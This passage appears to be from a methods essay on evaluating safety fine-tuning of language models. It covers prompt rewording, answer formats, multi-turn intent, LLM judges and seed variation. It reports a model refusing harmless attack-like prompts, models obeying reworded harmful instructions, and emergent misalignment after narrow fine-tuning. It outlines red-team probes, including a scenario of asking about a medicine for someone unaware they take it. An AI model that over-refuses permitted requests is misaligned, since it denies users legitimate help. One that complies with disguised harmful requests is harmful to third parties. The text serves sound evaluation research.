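Real models probably fall somewhere between C and D. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how often an 8-billion-parameter model refused harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The model refused 17.5% of the time, but it gave at least one proper answer in four tries on 91% of the prompts. If every prompt had carried the same 17.5% risk of refusal, it would have done so on 99.9% of them. The model refused the other 9% of prompts all four times, and those prompts account for about half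 of all its refusals.

The next step is to reword each request without changing what it asks for. Bianchi and colleagues found that even their model without safety training answered safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. Models that had learned from harmful questions also obeyed harmful instructions more often than models that had learned from harmful instructions. A safety test with only questions would miss these failures.

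The required answer format can also affect test results. Betley and colleagues' version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave more misaligned answers when asked to respond in Python or JSON, formats closer to its training data.

Requests should also develop over several turns, because users often don't explain what they want until a few messages in. A tester might ask an innocent question about a medicine and reveal two messages later that it is for someone who doesn't know they are taking it. All of LIMA's sensitive prompts were single messages. Before the team added dialogue examples, LIMA often lost track of ordinary conversations within three turns.

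A thorough test might use 300 sensitive prompts, each in three wordings, with five answers to each wording, plus 100 conversations. That makes 4,500 single answers per model, too many for most teams to read. An LLM judge can do the first pass if people check every answer it flags and a random sample of the rest. This check is needed because LLM judges can disagree, and Schreiber and Goldstein found only moderate agreement between two of them on 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.65.

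The report on such a test should give both the mean and the worst case, with separate figures for explicit and implicit intent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment after narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions, so a low average can hide a few questions that a model fails badly. The margin of error should depend mainly on the number of prompts (300), not the number of answers (4,500).

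To avoid the problem Nardo raised, people outside the team should write the prompts, and every model in the comparison should answer the same ones. Each sensitive prompt also needs a similar but harmless counterpart, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A separate group can then try to make each model fail within a fixed number of hours and report how many attempts it took.

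To judge the recipe and not just one model trained with it, a team has to train several models with different seeds and test each one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three models became misaligned with only one of the seeds, so a single run could have given the wrong impression of them.
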